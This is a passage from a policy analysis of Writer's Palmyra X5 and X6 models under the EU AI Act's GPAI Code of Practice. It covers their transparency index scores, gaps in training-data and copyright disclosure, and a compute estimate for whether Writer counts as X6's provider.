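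The Index gives companies credit for answering, even though their answers may be wrong. Writer assumed 0.4 kilowatts per chip in its electricity estimate, including the data centre's overheads, but an H100 chip alone can draw 0.7. If Writer used only H100s, as it said in one answer, the true figure was probably higher. The Code's documentation form also has a field for the energy used in training, and an error would matter more in a reply to the AI Office than in the Index.

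Companies can also earn points by admitting that they have nothing to report. Writer earned at least nine of its 72 points this way. It said, for example, that it had no public bug bounty or programme giving researchers access to the model, and that it didn't know the working conditions of the people who produced data for its suppliers. Four of the nine were for usage statistics on which Writer gave no figures. Wan and colleagues explain that companies selling to businesses often lack this information because their customers don't share it.

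One of these admissions relates to the Code's Transparency chapter. When the researchers asked what guidance Writer gives to developers who build on X5, the company replied that it offers the model "as is" and that users are accountable for using it responsibly. The Code requires Writer to give downstream providers more than that. But Writer also said it would give a technical report on X5's risks to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The Code allows companies to share information privately, so the public answer is not evidence of a breach.

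### What Writer left out

Half of Writer's 28 zeros concern its training data or its risk tests and safeguards. The table compares its answers on these subjects with what the Code and the AI Act require a company like Writer to publish.

| Subject | Writer's answer on Palmyra X5 | What must be public |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | None named | Names of large datasets, in the public summary |
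| Web crawling | No crawler or opt-out method named | Information about the company's own crawlers, under the Code and in the summary |
| Websites used | No breakdown | The most heavily scraped domains, in the summary |
| Licensed data | Used, but no sources named | Limited information, in the summary |
| Customers' data | Not used | Whether the company used it, in the summary |
| Synthetic data | Generated by one internal model | A description of that model, in the summary |
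| Results of risk tests | None | Nothing, for a model without systemic risk |

The zero on web crawling is the most relevant to the Code. Writer said its data included "high-volume ingestion from filtered web crawls", under the heading "open-domain content aggregators". This could mean that Writer ran a crawler, used collections made by others, or both. The Code's duty to publish crawler information applies only if Writer ran a crawler or had someone run one on its behalf. A website owner reading the answer in 2025 could not have told which crawler to block.

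Copyright is also missing from Writer's account of how it cleans data and tests models. Writer said it filters out low-quality text, toxic text and personal data. The researchers' sample answer included removing "potentially personal/copyrighted data", but Writer's similar list leaves out copyrighted data. Its list of risks covers bias, misinformation and harmful content, reliability, and privacy and security, but not the reproduction of protected works. Writer did set a threshold for memorised personal information that would block a model's release.

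These omissions suggest that copyright was not prominent in Writer's testing in 2025, but they don't show that Writer lacked the safeguards the Code requires. No indicator covered a copyright policy, infringing output or a contact for copyright complaints. Writer listed general email addresses for support, legal and privacy matters. A copyright holder could presumably use the legal one, but the Code requires a contact designated for copyright complaints.

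The other zeros are less telling, because only IBM named the sources of its licensed data and only four of the 13 companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models. Writer did publish some of its internal limits. For example, if more than 3 per cent of a model's test answers are flagged as toxic, Writer blocks the release and does more adversarial testing. It did not say how X5 performed against these limits.

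Writer's answers probably describe its practice before it signed the Code. Companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025 and could revise them in August and September. Reynolds, who announced the signature, was one of Writer's contacts for the Index. When the researchers asked about commitments to governments, Writer mentioned the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges organised by the European Commission, but not the Code. It added to several other answers during the review, so it could have updated this one.

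### Signatories and other companies

In the Index's published scores, the eight signatories, including xAI, averaged 45 and the five companies that had not signed averaged about 34, a gap of 11.2 points. Wan and colleagues describe signatories as tending to score "slightly higher". The gap depends entirely on IBM and Writer, because the other six signatories averaged only 32. Mistral signed the whole Code and scored 18, while AI21 Labs scored 66 without signing.

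Signing is therefore weak evidence of how open a company is. It also can't explain Writer's high score, because Writer prepared its report before the final Code came out. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code, as they acknowledge.

The kind of customer a company sells to may better explain its score. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so have reason to ask about the model. But Amazon, which the researchers also classed as selling mainly to businesses, scored 39, so this pressure does not work on every company.

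### The search for public summaries

The public summary of training content should eventually fill many of the gaps in Writer's answers, but very few summaries were available in January 2026. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched the web, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They found five documents to assess, none of them Writer's.

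Four were explicitly public summaries: those for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, SpeakLeash's Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. The fifth was a file accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but lacked its title. The researchers graded each document on transparency and usefulness, using up to 242 checks. Apertus did best, with an A and an A+, and the Microsoft file received a D and an F.

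Bria AI is the most useful comparison for Writer, because it also signed the Code and supplies businesses. Bria's summary scored 87 per cent for transparency, which shows that a smaller commercial developer can complete the template. But Bria said it trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information. Writer also used public internet data and synthetic data, so it has more to explain.

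Writer's absence from the five is weak evidence about Writer. The researchers first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, found no summaries, and then searched an index of open-source models. They could easily have missed a summary for a closed model such as Palmyra X5, and there was no standard place to look for one. The researchers called their search exhaustive but worried that they had missed some summaries.

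Writer's summary for X5 is not due until 2 August 2027, so Writer would not have been late even if it had published nothing for that model. The search ended about seven months before Writer released Palmyra X6, so it cannot show whether Writer published a summary for X6.

### Palmyra X6 and the one-third test

Writer told the Stanford researchers that X5 was "not dependent on or derived from any model". X6, which Writer launched on 13 August 2026, is derived from another model. SiliconANGLE reported that Writer made it by post-training (further training) Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6* confirms this, and IT Brief UK attributes the same information to Writer itself.

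The extra time for older models does not cover X6. If Writer counts as its provider and offers it in the EU, the documentation, copyright policy and public summary were due at launch. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers eleven days before the launch.

Writer is normally the provider only if its additional training took more than a third of the computation used to train GLM 5.2. The Commission's guidelines use computation as an indicator of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

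Z.ai has disclosed enough for a rough estimate. GLM 5.2 builds on an earlier model, GLM-5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website. Another article there, *GLM-5 Scales Up*, reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens and that the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. The formula used earlier for X5 gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) = 6.8 × 10^24 FLOPs

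A third of this is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. The real threshold is somewhat higher because Z.ai trained GLM 5.2 further, but it did not disclose how much computation that took.

Ordinary post-training would fall far short of the threshold. To reach it, Writer would have to train GLM 5.2 on about 9.5 trillion more tokens, over twice as many as in all of X5's pre-training. It fine-tuned X5 on only 80 billion tokens. Training an agent by trial and error can take much more computation than fine-tuning, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Writer could probably have paid for a modification on this scale, which would cost about $2.6 million at $2 per chip-hour and 50 per cent efficiency. But The Next Web describes building on GLM 5.2 as a way to keep costs down, and spending that much would have defeated much of the purpose. Writer is therefore probably not the provider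 of X6 under this test, but being certain would require its own computation figures.

If nobody could estimate the computation used to train GLM 5.2, the guidelines would replace it with a fixed figure, which is 10^23 FLOPs if the original model has no systemic risk. The threshold would then be a third of that figure, nearly 70 times lower than the estimate above, and Writer could reach it by training on about 140 billion tokens. But Z.ai's figures for GLM-5 allow a reasonable estimate, so the higher threshold seems the right one.

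If Writer stayed below the threshold, the duties for the underlying model rest with Z.ai. Z.ai might not have to prepare the technical documentation, because it released GLM 5.2 under an open licence, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary if it has placed the model on the EU market. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM 5.2.

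If Writer does not count as the developer of X6, the AI Office may not have sole supervision of Writer's agents that run on it, and national authorities could be responsible for them instead.

If Writer did exceed the one-third threshold, making it the provider, X6 could also fall under the Safety and Security chapter, which Writer has so far not needed to apply and which imposes much heavier duties than documenting its own changes. X6 would then have taken at least 9.1 × 10^24 FLOPs in total, including the computation behind the original model. That is only 9 per cent below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and Z.ai's further training of GLM 5.2 might be enough to close the gap.

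### Supervision during 2026

The signatories have had a taskforce since 30 January 2026. Writer's two public statements on the Code date from August 2025, so they cannot show whether Writer joined the taskforce. Even membership would show only that Writer takes part in discussions about the Code.

Formal supervision is more likely to reveal whether Writer complies. When the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, X6 had been on sale for less than two weeks. Writer is not publicly known to have received one, but a company can receive and answer a request without announcing it. The AI Office can also send a request without suspecting a breach, and if it sent Writer none, it may not have reviewed Writer's documents at all.

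In October 2026 Writer launched watermarking for AI-generated content. It had released X5 without a watermark because it considered detection a low priority for a model used mainly by businesses whose users log in. Watermarking is not evidence that Writer follows the Code, because the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies to AI systems and is separate from the duties for GPAI models.
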